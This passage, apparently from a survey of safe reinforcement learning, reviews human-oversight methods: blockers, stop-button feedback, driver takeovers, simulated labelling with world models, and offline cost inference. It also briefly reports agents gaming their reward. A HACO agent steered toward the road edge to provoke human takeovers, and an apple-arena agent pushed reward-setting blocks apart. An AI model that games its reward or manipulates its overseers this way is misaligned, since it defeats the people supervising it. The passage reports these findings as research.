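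Their remedy was a second network, the *fear model*, which estimates the probability $F(s')$ that the next state $s'$ will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states from a permanent store, so it doesn't forget. The agent learns the value $Q$ of each action from the target

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. On the hill, the agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues also prove that the fear costs little if a good policy rarely goes near danger. With rewards between 0 and 1, a perfect fear model, and an optimal policy that spends at most a share $\epsilon$ of its time in dangerous states, the average reward falls by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.005.

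In the game Seaquest, the fear model raised the score but left the death rate about the same. It learns only from catastrophes that have already happened, so it can prevent repeats but not the first few. A blocker trained on actions a person stopped can learn without any catastrophes, and it can't forget because nobody retrains it while the agent learns. Both studies used small networks and algorithms from the mid-2010s, so rates of forgetting may differ in newer systems.

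### Safer agents make labels more expensive

To train a blocker, a person has to see enough unsafe proposals, and in between they have to look at all the safe ones. Saunders and colleagues express the total human time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per unsafe proposal, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of unsafe proposals the blocker needs in its training data.

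In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, saw one unsafe proposal in every 166 observations, and collected 120 of them. The total is

$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 4.4 hours. The cost was low because a new agent blunders into the forbidden zone constantly. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid it, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

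$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

which is about 110 days without a break, or more than 300 eight-hour shifts. Saunders and colleagues don't think a person can process an observation in less than a tenth of a second, and even at that speed the job would take two weeks of continuous work.

A company would prefer to put the cautious agent on a real robot, but a person would have to watch it for months to see enough mistakes to train a blocker. Saunders and colleagues suggest instead letting a reckless agent seek out danger while the person watches, since blocked mistakes hurt nobody. To prevent all harm, the person has to block every unsafe action. If a person blocks 99 out of 100, collecting 120 examples would let through about 1.2 violations on average, and the chance of having none would be only about 30%.

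Rare dangers also increase the time a person must spend supervising. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms that have ledges to fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames. They conclude that their version of the method would not scale to most other Atari games or to more complicated environments. The method does save time in games where the dangers come early. In Space Invaders, a person labelled about 40,000 frames in four hours. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018), in a short later version of *Trial without Error*, estimate that supervising all 5 million frames would have taken 125 hours. At the person's labelling speed, that estimate is right only if they had to check one frame in four.

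Several of their other proposals aim to reduce how much the person has to watch. The person could take a break while the agent is in familiar territory and come back when it approaches somewhere new. In slower tasks, the software could hold any action that might lead to a new state and ask the person about it later. Both approaches need a detector that never misses a new danger.

### What the person has to be able to do

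A person can block an unsafe action only if the environment is slow enough for them to see the proposed action, judge it and respond. Saunders and colleagues could slow down an Atari game, but no one can slow down road traffic or a falling cup to give the person more time. Computer tasks can be slowed down, but that could make training too slow to be useful.

The person must also be able to prevent the harm at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues chose rules that make this possible in all three games. A Pong paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone, and the overseer needs no skill at the game to see that. Losing a point in Pong is harder to prevent. The agent's decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier, and by the time the loss is obvious, no action can prevent it. To prevent lost points, an overseer would have to play Pong well and plan ahead. Driving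 includes both kinds of harm. A driver can brake for a car that is drifting out of its lane, but a car that enters a bend too fast on ice is already in danger before anything looks wrong.

Finally, the person has to stay attentive for hours while little happens. Saunders and colleagues needed only 4.5 hours of a person's time per game, but labeling errors still caused most of the deaths in Road Runner.

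### Looking further ahead

A blocker that could predict where an action leads could deal with harms that build up over many steps. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Look Before You Leap*, trained several classifiers to imitate a person's blocking decisions and combined them with a learned model of how the environment responds. Before each real action, their system, MBHI, simulates the steps that would follow. If those steps lead to a catastrophe, MBHI blocks the action and plans a safe alternative. Xu and colleagues report fewer catastrophes than with the methods they compared it to. MBHI can protect only as far ahead as the learned model is accurate, and the model is likely to be least reliable in situations the agent has never been in.

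Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, used a learned model mainly to save human time. Their agent explored at random for 50 episodes and learned to predict the effect of each action. It then used these predictions to plan for 150 episodes. The successful runs provided a starting policy for another 1,000 episodes of ordinary reinforcement learning. A person blocked unsafe actions for the first 25 episodes, at most 1,000 steps, and then an automated blocker took over.

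They tested this on two small grids, one with fire squares and the other an island surrounded by water. The table shows how many times the agent entered a forbidden square during training.

| Grid | Standard agent | Standard agent with blocker | Planning agent | Planning agent with blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire squares | 162 | 54 | 49 | 7 |
| Island | 188 | 157 | 100 | 22 |

The combination of planning and blocking had the fewest violations on both grids, but still had some on each. Prakash and colleagues used blockers trained on only 1,000 labelled steps, because a perfect blocker would have hidden the differences between the agents. On the island, the blocker trained on the planning agent's data had caught every unsafe action in a separate test set. The one trained on the standard agent's data had caught 96%, but the standard agent still entered the water 157 times, compared with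 188 times without a blocker. Most likely, the agents went on to meet situations that the test set didn't cover, as the Road Runner agent had.

With 2,000 labelled steps, both blockers caught every unsafe action in the test set. The blocker trained on the planning agent's data raised no false alarms, while about one in five of the other blocker's blocks was unnecessary.

### Learning from a stop signal

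In many real settings, a person can't supply a better action but can press a stop button. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what an agent can infer from this. A stop shows that something was wrong, but it doesn't reveal which state the person was worried about, or how far away it was. They therefore model the person's decision as

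$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi)=1-\exp\Big(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\pi\Big]\Big).$$

The expectation is the total danger the person foresees if the agent continues from state $s$ with policy $\pi$. $\gamma$ describes how far ahead the person looks, and $\alpha$ how readily they press the button. If the person foresees no danger, the probability of a stop is zero. If $\alpha=1$ and the foreseen danger is a single collision of cost 1, five steps away, the probability is about 28% for $\gamma=0.8$ and 58% for $\gamma=0.97$. A person who looks further ahead therefore stops the agent earlier. The learner estimates $c$ from the stops and from the runs that nobody stopped.

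In the model, the overseer can fail to block an unsafe act. If the agent heads straight for a collision from far away and the person decides independently at every step whether to press the button, then for $\gamma=0.8$ and $\alpha=1$ the chance that they never press it in time is $e^{-1/(1-0.8)}=e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. A thousand such approaches would therefore produce about seven violations.

Poletti and colleagues used these values for a simulated teacher. A robot in a flat arena had to reach a goal among five hazards, and it learned about the hazards from 100 rounds of interaction with the teacher, each with ten pieces of feedback. It then earned about five times as much reward as the best agent that had no information about the hazards. But the robot had first trained for 500 epochs only to reach the goal, with no protection, and the reported results don't include any collisions during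 that training.

One hundred volunteers watched nine videos of the robot and said whether and when they would stop it. In three of the four videos with reported results, the typical human stop was close to what the formula predicts for some value of $\gamma$, but in the fourth it was not. A learner that misjudges how cautious its overseer is will misjudge where the danger lies, so it would have to estimate $\gamma$ for each person.

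### Taking the wheel

A person supervising a car can take over, steer out of trouble and hand back control. This gives the learner a correct action as well as a warning. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained agents this way in a driving simulator with traffic, cones and other obstacles. The person kept their hands on a steering wheel and pressed a paddle to take control. The method, HACO, uses no reward. At each takeover, the agent learns to value the person's action above its own choice, which the simulator never executed. The agent is also penalized for causing the takeover.

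The simulator counted collisions during training. The comparison includes PPO and SAC, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and CPO, an algorithm for constrained problems, all of which learned alone from a hand-written reward and cost. HG-DAgger and IWR, earlier methods that also learn from human takeovers, started from 30,000 recorded steps of human driving, which are included in their totals.

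| Method | Steps of data | Violations in training | Success in new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a penalty | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 69% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 11,640 | 51% |
| CPO | 1,000,000 | 4,360 | 21% |
| SAC with a penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 73% |
| IWR, human takeover | 50,000 | 77 | 64% |
| HG-DAgger, human takeover | 50,000 | 38 | 4% |
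| HACO, human takeover | 30,000 | 30 | 83% |

HACO had about 60 times fewer violations than the safest method without a person, and it drove at least as well. Most of the difference came from the person making training about 33 times shorter. The person also made each step somewhat safer, with about one violation per thousand steps for HACO, compared with 1.8 for SAC-Lagrangian and 24 for PPO with a penalty.

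The 30 violations happened while a person watched the road the whole time, ready to take over. Training took about 50 minutes, so there was a collision roughly every 100 seconds. The person was in control for about 28% of the steps. When the researchers asked for rarer, longer takeovers, the agent's success rate in new scenes fell from 83% to 40%.

Li, Peng and Zhou also found that a takeover is an imperfect label. People react late, and by the time they take control, the agent may already be correcting its mistake. The learner then treats a good action as a mistake. When HACO applied a fixed penalty for every takeover, the trained agent stayed where it was. They solved this by making the penalty depend on how much the agent's action differed from the person's. When they removed the penalty altogether, the agent learned to drive towards the edge of the road so that the person would take over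 and steer for it, and it was useless on its own. People also tend to brake when they rescue a car, and the agents learned to drive slowly and give way too often.

HACO comes with a bound on violations during training. If the person's own actions are unsafe with probability at most $\epsilon$, and the chance that they let an unsafe action through is at most $\kappa$, then

$$V_\gamma \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big[\epsilon+\kappa+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}K\Big].$$

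Here $V_\gamma$ is the expected number of violations, with later ones discounted by $\gamma$, and $K$ measures how wide a range of actions the person permits. (The published theorem has $\epsilon^2$ in the last term, but this looks like a mistake, because the line before it in the proof has $\epsilon$.) With $\gamma=0.99$, $K=1$ and both error rates at one in a thousand, the bound is about 10, while an agent that committed a violation at every step would have $V_\gamma=100$. Nearly all of the 10 comes from the last term, which grows with $K$. The bound would be zero only if the person never made a mistake, and Li, Peng and Zhou did not measure how often their overseers made one.

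### Robots trained with takeovers

By 2026, takeovers had become a common way to train real robots, partly because they prevent hardware damage. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, trained a robot hand with 16 joints to pick up objects, place them and open a drawer. The operator pressed a foot pedal to take over, under a fixed rule to do so only when the hand was about to drop the object or leave its workspace. The pedal labelled every time step automatically. A predictor learned how likely a takeover was at the next step, and the policy received a penalty for moving towards states where a takeover was likely.

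This predictor resembles a blocker, but it discourages actions instead of vetoing them, and the operator remained the real safeguard. In the drawer task, the operator ended up controlling 1.8% of recent steps, compared with 11.3% in the same kind of training without the predictor. In tests without human help, the hand succeeded in 85% to 100% of attempts, depending on the task. Yin and colleagues ran each experiment once, with one operator. They measured only the success rate and the share of steps under human control, so how often the hand dropped something during training is unknown.

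They kept the predictor out of the reward because it predicts an operator's habits, which may have little to do with danger. For example, in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote control supervised simulated robots on three tasks and tended to take over when the robot stopped making progress. Their corrections were better than the robot's own action in only 52% to 70% of cases. A classifier trained on such takeovers would learn to predict impatience as well as danger. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) deals with this by restricting takeovers to situations that are unsafe or that the robot could not recover from, so the installer doesn't correct behaviour that is merely clumsy. The installer usually steps in less often as the robot improves, so labels of danger become scarcer, as the labour formula predicts.

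Taking control can itself be dangerous. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, cites evidence that a robot can jerk suddenly at takeover if its pose doesn't match the operator's. Yin and colleagues avoided this by having the robot hand start from its current position and copy only the operator's movements from then on.

Other researchers try to give the person more warning. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) shows the operator a preview of the robot's next movement, overlaid on the real workspace, so that they can take over before an error. The system pairs the movement the robot would have made with the person's correction, and the robot learns to prefer the correction. This applies the 2017 idea to whole movements instead of single actions, and the rejected movement becomes training data without the robot having to carry it out.

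Supervision remains expensive, and supervisors get tired. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call this the "human bottleneck" and try to train robots without a supervisor. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to interrupt the robot, what to do instead and when to give back control, while a person stands by to take over if the agent gets it wrong.

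## Can people label simulated behaviour instead?

People can label simulated behaviour, and in published experiments agents trained this way broke the rules far less often than agents that learned by trial and error. But if developers build the simulator from recorded experience, the amount of exposure to real danger depends on how much dangerous experience the recordings must include.

### How ReQueST works

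*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which later work on simulated labelling builds on. ReQueST trains a *reward model* to predict how good or bad each step is. Unsafe steps get a negative reward, so the reward model also serves as a cost model.

Developers first record rollouts in the real environment, without labels, and train a world model on them. One part of the world model learns where rollouts tend to start, and another predicts the next state from the current state and action. Together they give the probability of any rollout $\tau$:

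$$p(\tau)\propto p(s_0)\prod_{t}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

A rollout in which the robot jumps from one corner of the platform to another in a single step would get a very low probability.

The software then composes rollouts to show to a person. It searches for the rollout that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how useful a label would be and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the rollout has to be. ReQueST uses four versions of $J$. The table shows what each one searches for and what the resulting clips looked like in a car-racing game.

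| The search looks for | Purpose of the label | Clip in the racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between several copies of the reward model | Change uncertain predictions | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| The highest predicted reward | Expose bad behaviour that the model rates as good | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| The lowest predicted reward | Supply unsafe examples | The car leaves the road as fast as possible |
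| Novelty | Cover behaviour nobody has labelled | The car stands still |

The person labels each step of a clip as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model learns to predict the labels. The predicted reward is

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=\sum_{c}p(c\mid s,a,s')\,R_c ,$$

where $p(c\mid s,a,s')$ is the predicted probability of label $c$ for the step from $s$ to $s'$, and $R_c$ is a fixed reward for that label. In one task, a good step earned 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. If a step has a 60% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, which is worse than standing still.

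After each batch of labels, the software retrains the reward model and composes new clips. These clips show which behaviour the model currently rates best and worst, so the person can check the ratings and stop labelling when they look right.

The agent then uses both models to plan. It simulates many possible action sequences, adds up the predicted rewards for each, executes the start of the best sequence and plans again. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. The agent never has to practise in the real environment.

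### Unsafe states the agent never visited

Reddy and colleagues tested this on a flat square with a goal near one corner and a trap near the opposite corner. During training, the agent started on the goal's side and rarely came near the trap. In the test, it started on the trap's side. ReQueST's reward model classified all the unsafe states as unsafe, and the agent never entered the trap. For comparison, the researchers trained reward models on labels of the agent's real rollouts. These models classified none of the unsafe states as unsafe, and their agents ended up in the trap in 75% of test runs.

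The experiment was easier than this sounds. The researchers wrote the rule for the agent's movement by hand instead of training a world model. They also set $\lambda$ to zero and made each clip a single step from the start to any point on the square, so the software could request a label for every position, whether or not the agent could reach it. A script replaced the human labeller and checked whether the point lay inside the trap. The result shows that a reward model can learn about a danger nobody has visited, provided the software can represent the dangerous state and the labeller can recognise it. The experiment didn't test whether a world model can predict the danger from recordings.

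The racing game did use a learned world model, which the researchers trained on random driving. When they let the software search freely, it produced clips a person could not have understood, so they restricted it to rollouts the world model could generate. When they left out each type of clip in turn, leaving out those with the lowest predicted reward reduced the agent's performance most, because unsafe states were otherwise rare in the data.

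Random driving can itself cause violations. Reddy and colleagues reply that developers can reuse one world model for many tasks. If the random driving causes 200 violations and the developers train agents for ten tasks, that averages 20 violations per task. The argument works for dents and scratches, but not if one of the 200 violations kills someone.

### The apple platform with human labellers

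Rahtz and colleagues replaced the random exploration and the scripted labeller with people. Twenty contractors steered the agent around the apple arena, told to explore as thoroughly as possible without falling off. They produced 15,000 rollouts, or about 10 million frames. The world model learned to predict future camera images from past images and actions.

A contractor then drew reward curves for 500 short clips of simulated random behaviour. After a first round of training, the software generated 200 more clips, half with the highest predicted reward and half with the lowest.

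The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent moving at random ate one and the standard agent ate all three. The standard agent fell 900 times. If the contractors had 3 to 20 times fewer violations, they fell roughly 45 to 300 times, in at most about 2% of the recordings. Rahtz and colleagues did not try hard to prevent these falls, and they expect that paying contractors to be careful would bring the number close to zero. If the recordings came from people doing work they would have done anyway, the method would add no violations.

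The researchers' count leaves out any violations that happened while they were choosing the reward model's settings. They chose these by running agents in the actual arena, because the model's error on held-out labels was a poor predictor of how well the agent would behave. They acknowledge that this would be impossible in a real application. They couldn't test the agents in the learned simulator because its predictions didn't stay coherent for a whole run. Apples sometimes flickered in and out of view, and the scene sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours. Planning was also slow, taking about 15 minutes on 50 machines for a run that lasted 15 seconds in the arena.

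When contractors gave the three labels from the original ReQueST instead of drawing curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about ten of the 500 random clips showed it eating an apple, so the reward model had very few examples to learn the task from.

A second version of the arena tested for tampering. The distance between two red blocks set the size of the reward the environment gave the agent. Touching a block counted as unsafe because it could corrupt the reward. The standard agent pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which gave it a high reward for the rest of the run, and barely ate any apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, since its reward came from human judgements of simulated clips instead of the blocks. But in the smaller arenas, where the blocks stood close to the apples, it often bumped into the blocks.

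### A person drives inside the simulator

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, asked for comparisons between two simulated clips instead of labels on single steps. Their method, MoP-RL, obtains the clips as a by-product of planning in the learned simulator. It needed far fewer interactions with the environment than comparison-based learning without a learned simulator.

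In both methods, the person has to wait while the software generates the clips. When Kazantzidis and colleagues ran ReQueST on the racing game, each clip of 50 steps took more than three minutes to compute. The best reward model needed 75 clips, or about four hours of waiting. In their own method, DROPJ, a person creates the clips by driving in the learned simulator.

The researchers recorded 600 rollouts by playing the game themselves, mostly safely but sometimes leaving the road on purpose, and trained a world model on the recordings. A user then drove in the world model's simulation of the game with the arrow keys for ten runs of about 30 seconds each, deliberately visiting unsafe states. The software cut this driving into clips of 20 steps and showed the user 500 pairs. For each pair, the user said whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which one they preferred. The researchers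 trained a reward model on these answers, and the car used both models to plan its driving in the actual game.

For comparison, the researchers tested simpler kinds of feedback on clips from the user's own simulated driving. The table shows how much labelling each method needed to produce its best model.

| Method | What the person provides | Answers | Seconds per answer | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
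| ReQueST | A label for each step | 3,675 | 1.7 | 102 min |
| Own driving, step labels | A label for each step | 2,205 | 1.7 | 61 min |
| Own driving, comparisons | The better clip | 500 | 7.1 | 59 min |
| Own driving, comparisons with ties | The better clip, or "equal" | 500 | 7.4 | 62 min |
| DROPJ | The safety of each clip, then the better one | 500 | 7.9 | 66 min |

The ReQueST figure excludes the four hours of waiting, and the others exclude the five minutes of driving. Asking about safety added less than a second per answer.

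DROPJ turns the answers into numerical targets. Let $\Delta$ be the total predicted reward of the first clip minus that of the second. The reward model then predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} .$$

If only the first clip is safe, the target for $p$ is 1. If both are safe and the person prefers the first, the target is 0.75. If both are unsafe or equally good, it is 0.5. The model matches a target $\mu$ when $\Delta=\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$, which is 0 for a target of 0.5 and about 1.1 for a target of 0.75. No finite difference matches a target of 1, so training keeps raising the safe clip's reward relative to the unsafe one's. The model therefore learns to reward safety more than speed. Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a theorem, but their proof only shows that safety answers change the model more than preference answers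 do while it is still uncertain, and it sets no limit on how often the car leaves the road.

In the game, the DROPJ car slowed down for bends and almost never touched the grass, while cars trained on plain comparisons often cut corners or spun out. The next table gives the p-values for the differences between the best models, each tested in ten runs. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

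| Methods compared | Game score | Share of steps on grass |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST and step labels | 0.061 | 1.000 |
| Step labels and DROPJ | 0.0002 | 0.015 |
| Comparisons and comparisons with ties | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Comparisons and DROPJ | 0.16 | 0.004 |
| Comparisons with ties and DROPJ | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Comparisons with ties and an agent trained on the true reward | 0.038 | 0.017 |

The user's own driving mainly saved time, since with the same kind of label it didn't make the car safer than ReQueST did. The safety questions reduced driving on grass but led to a lower score than comparisons with ties. A second person later repeated the DROPJ labelling, and the resulting car scored about 2,090 points with no steps on grass. An agent that trained by trial and error on the true reward scored about 2,800 but spent roughly 50,000 steps on grass while learning.

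Wrong answers hurt mainly when the pair included an unsafe clip. When the researchers scrambled 60% of the answers for pairs in which both clips were safe, the DROPJ car lost some points but stayed on the road. It withstood up to about 10% wrong answers for pairs with an unsafe clip, but failed beyond 15%. The Road Runner blocker had a similar weakness.

In a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, the user also had to name the most serious problem in each pair. The researchers could make the car more careful about one danger by raising the target for it, but the dangers interacted. When they lowered the target for collisions from 1 to 0.98, the car also hit more potholes, because the other cars pushed it into them. With all the dangers present, keeping the safety targets above the target for ordinary preferences no longer made the car safer overall. It collided with fewer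 cars but drove over more grass and potholes.

Kazantzidis and colleagues report zero violations during training because the agent trained only in the simulator. They assume that the recordings already exist, so they don't count the times they left the road to make the recordings, or say how often that happened. If 1% of the 600,000 recorded steps had been on grass, the true total would be 6,000 steps, still far below 50,000.

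### Where the unsafe outcomes come from

Rahtz and colleagues tested whether the recordings need to contain violations. They removed every recording in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block, trained a new world model on the rest, had contractors label new clips and trained new reward models. The finished agents were about as safe as before in both arenas. Kazantzidis and colleagues advise developers to include past failures, or controlled ones such as a vehicle rolling gently into a foam barrier, but they didn't test this advice. They varied how many recordings the world model learned from and found that 25 were almost enough and 10 were too few, but they never removed the unsafe ones.

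The two positions are easier to reconcile when labellers don't need to see a violation. In the apple arena, the instructions had asked people to go near the edge, so the safe recordings showed it from many angles. Because of this, and because the contractors scored positions near the edge as unsafe, the simulator never had to show a fall.

Rahtz and colleagues call such positions *near-unsafe states*. A reward model that penalises them keeps the agent away from the harm. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend the same approach for catastrophes, and would treat a car close to a cliff as already unsafe. In their racing game, however, driving on the grass was itself unsafe, so the simulator had to model it, and a world model trained only on road driving would have no examples of it.

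The robot with the porcelain cup is a harder case because it has hardly any near-unsafe states. Every safe recording shows a closed gripper, so if the planner evaluates opening it, the simulator has to predict the result of an action that nobody has taken at that height. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording the robot as it drops plastic cups, in the hope that the world model will generalise. The simulator would only have to show the porcelain cup leaving the gripper, since the person watching knows that it would break.

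They also suggest that an agent that doesn't understand the drop may still be safe if it stays close to the behaviour people rated highly, which here means carrying the cup with the gripper closed. This doesn't work when the danger lies on the way to the goal, as the blocks did.

A simulation can make unsafe behaviour look safe if failures are missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model trained on recordings that never showed a robot entering a certain danger zone. When the model simulated the robot driving into that zone, the predicted images showed it jumping to a safe place instead. A person labelling that clip would mark it safe, which would be correct for the images even though the real robot would have entered the danger zone.

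*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) found a similar bias in four published robot world models, which often predicted outcomes close to success for actions that had failed when the researchers tried them. In tests on a physical robot arm, a model given extra training on only successful runs still predicted such outcomes for 90% of the failures. Adding failures to the training data cut this to 33%. When the robot's actions were noisy, the world model in *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) also predicted successes that would not have happened, and training on noisy runs reduced the error.

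However, *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) adapted a world model to robot tasks using only successful demonstrations, and the model still produced realistic failures. In its simulated rollouts, the arm stopped short of an object or drifted away after touching it. These failures are close to success, though, and the model may have learned about them before it was adapted.

ReQueST and DROPJ use the world model both to generate clips for people to label and to plan the agent's actions. For labelling, the model only has to produce recognisable failures, whatever actions led to them, but planning requires it to predict failure for the particular actions that would cause it. A model that can do the first but not the second would give people useful clips and then lead the agent to choose unsafe actions, because it would predict that they will go well.

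Researchers in 2026 have been adding failures to the training data, mostly without relying on the robot's own accidents. *WorldGuide* (2026) creates failures by disturbing a simulated robot's movements and by using half-trained policies. *ProWorld* (2026) collects them in a hand-built simulator. *FailureGen* (2026) transfers the motion from a recorded failure to the scene of a successful run, so one real accident can produce many simulated ones.

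The kind of failure seems to matter more than the number. *World Models Dream of Success* created failures by altering the actions in successful demonstrations by varying amounts and running them in simulation or on the robot. After training on these failures, the gap between the model's scores for success and failure was 0.124, compared with 0.014 after training on the same number of failures from the robot's ordinary runs. If this holds more widely, developers could need only a few real violations and could choose mild ones, such as a missed grasp. But for a danger like a falling cup, even one real example may do too much harm.

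### Hand-built simulators

With a hand-built simulator, nobody has to record anything dangerous. Engineers write the shapes, masses and physical laws into a program, which calculates a fall from a platform or the drop of a cup. The agent can explore at random and people can label its worst behaviour without endangering anyone or anything at that stage. People still have to provide labels, because physics does not determine how close to a pedestrian is too close.

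Building the simulator takes a lot of work because engineers have to reconstruct each real environment by hand, according to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026). The simulator is also never exact. Suppose people label a simulated robot as safe when it stops 10 centimetres from the ledge, but the real floor is wet and the robot slides 15 centimetres further. The real robot falls even though the labels were correct for the simulation. Some violations then happen during deployment instead of training, when engineers may not expect them.

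Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, point out that results in hand-built simulators often correlate poorly with results on real robots. Their learned simulator ranked robot policies correctly and reproduced the arm's movements well, but it struggled to simulate realistic contact between the robot and objects, which is when many accidents happen.

### Are learned simulators good enough for safety labels?

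Learned simulators have improved a lot since the apple experiment. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between success rates in its simulator and on real robots. A vision-language model, not a person, scored the simulated runs, and it scored task progress rather than safety.

A simulator's predictions can correlate perfectly with real results and still underestimate accidents. Suppose three policies complete 80%, 90% and 96% of their real runs without an accident, and the simulator predicts 90%, 95% and 98%. The correlation is 1, but the predicted accident rates are half the real ones. A developer could use the simulator to pick the best policy but not to decide whether that policy is safe enough.

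*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a direct search for unsafe behaviour. The researchers used a version of Google's video model Veo to edit hazards into pictures of a robot's workspace and simulate what the robot would do. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a human hand on the way. The researchers then rebuilt such scenes with real props and saw the unsafe behaviour that the simulator had predicted. This is good evidence that a learned simulator can reveal some dangers before they happen, but it doesn't show how many the simulator misses. Measuring that would also require real tests of the scenes that looked safe in simulation.

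Developers can also describe a failure in words and have *StressDream* (2026) steer a video model to generate futures in which it happens. This resembles ReQueST's search for clips with the lowest predicted reward, and it could give labellers examples that ordinary simulation rarely produces. But a generated accident may be physically impossible, and labelling it could make the agent avoid something harmless.

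DROPJ offers some of the most direct evidence on whether people can label such videos reliably. Two people answered the same 600 pairs of simulated clips, and both skipped 172 of them, partly because the images contained artefacts and partly because the case was ambiguous. Among the pairs both people answered, they disagreed on 6 of the 293 in which at least one clip was unsafe, and on 22 of the 97 in which both clips were safe. So the two people agreed well about danger when they could see it, but more than a quarter of the pairs were no use for labelling.

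Skipped clips could contain the situations that matter, because a world model is least reliable where it has little data. Rahtz and colleagues told their contractors to draw a score of zero whenever the image became too blurry to interpret. Ordinary stretches with no apple in view also scored zero, so any danger that the simulator couldn't render clearly would have counted as neutral.

A world model can also remove a danger before anyone sees it, because it usually compresses each image into a short list of numbers. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can end up with the same numbers. A safety check that uses those numbers must either allow both states or block both. In DROPJ, the reward model and the user's video both depend on the compressed version, so if the compression removes a pothole, the user sees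 a clear road and labels it safe.

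## Can the labels come from behaviour already on record?

People can label recordings of past behaviour instead of simulations. This causes no new violations because the agent doesn't act during labelling. However, violations may have occurred when the recordings were made, and a cost model trained on the recordings is reliable only for situations like those they contain.

### From a log to a policy

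A *log* is a collection of rollouts by earlier systems or human operators. People label the rollouts, and developers fit a cost model to the labels and use it to assign a cost to every step in the log. They then train a policy on the log alone, without letting it act, which is called *offline reinforcement learning*. The training problem is the constrained one from before with one more condition:

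$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,\qquad D(\pi\,\|\,\mu)\le\epsilon .$$

Here $\mu$ is the behaviour that produced the log, $D$ measures how far the policy's choices differ from it, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. Without this limit, training would favour actions that nobody had tried, because the log has no data to correct optimistic estimates of them.

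Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, applied the procedure to simulated highway driving and a simulated robot arm. Each log contained 5,000 rollouts by agents trained for reward without regard to safety. In place of a human labeller, a script marked the first unsafe step in each rollout and cut off the rest, as if a supervisor had pressed a stop button.

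The mark doesn't show which earlier steps led to the trouble. Their method, RCI, trains a network to predict a rollout's total cost (1 if it ends in a stop, 0 if it doesn't) from the steps so far. Each step then gets the change in the prediction as its cost:

$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1}+\delta_t .$$

$\hat C_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, starting from zero. The correction $\delta_t$ is zero except at the last step, where it equals the actual label minus the final prediction. If the predictions after four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, and the rollout ended in a stop, the four costs are 0.1, 0, 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 1. Most of the cost is assigned to the third step, perhaps a lane change into a small gap.

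Since the costs always add up to the original label, the same policies stay within the limit as before, even if the network assigns a cost to the wrong step. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that the network learns which situations tend to precede violations, not which actions cause them. They report roughly five times fewer violations across the two tasks. In the driving task, the policy earned about as much reward as one that ignored safety. When the script misplaced the stop by up to 15 steps or mislabelled a fifth of the rollouts, RCI's violation rate rose less than those of two simpler ways of assigning costs.

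### Who committed the violations

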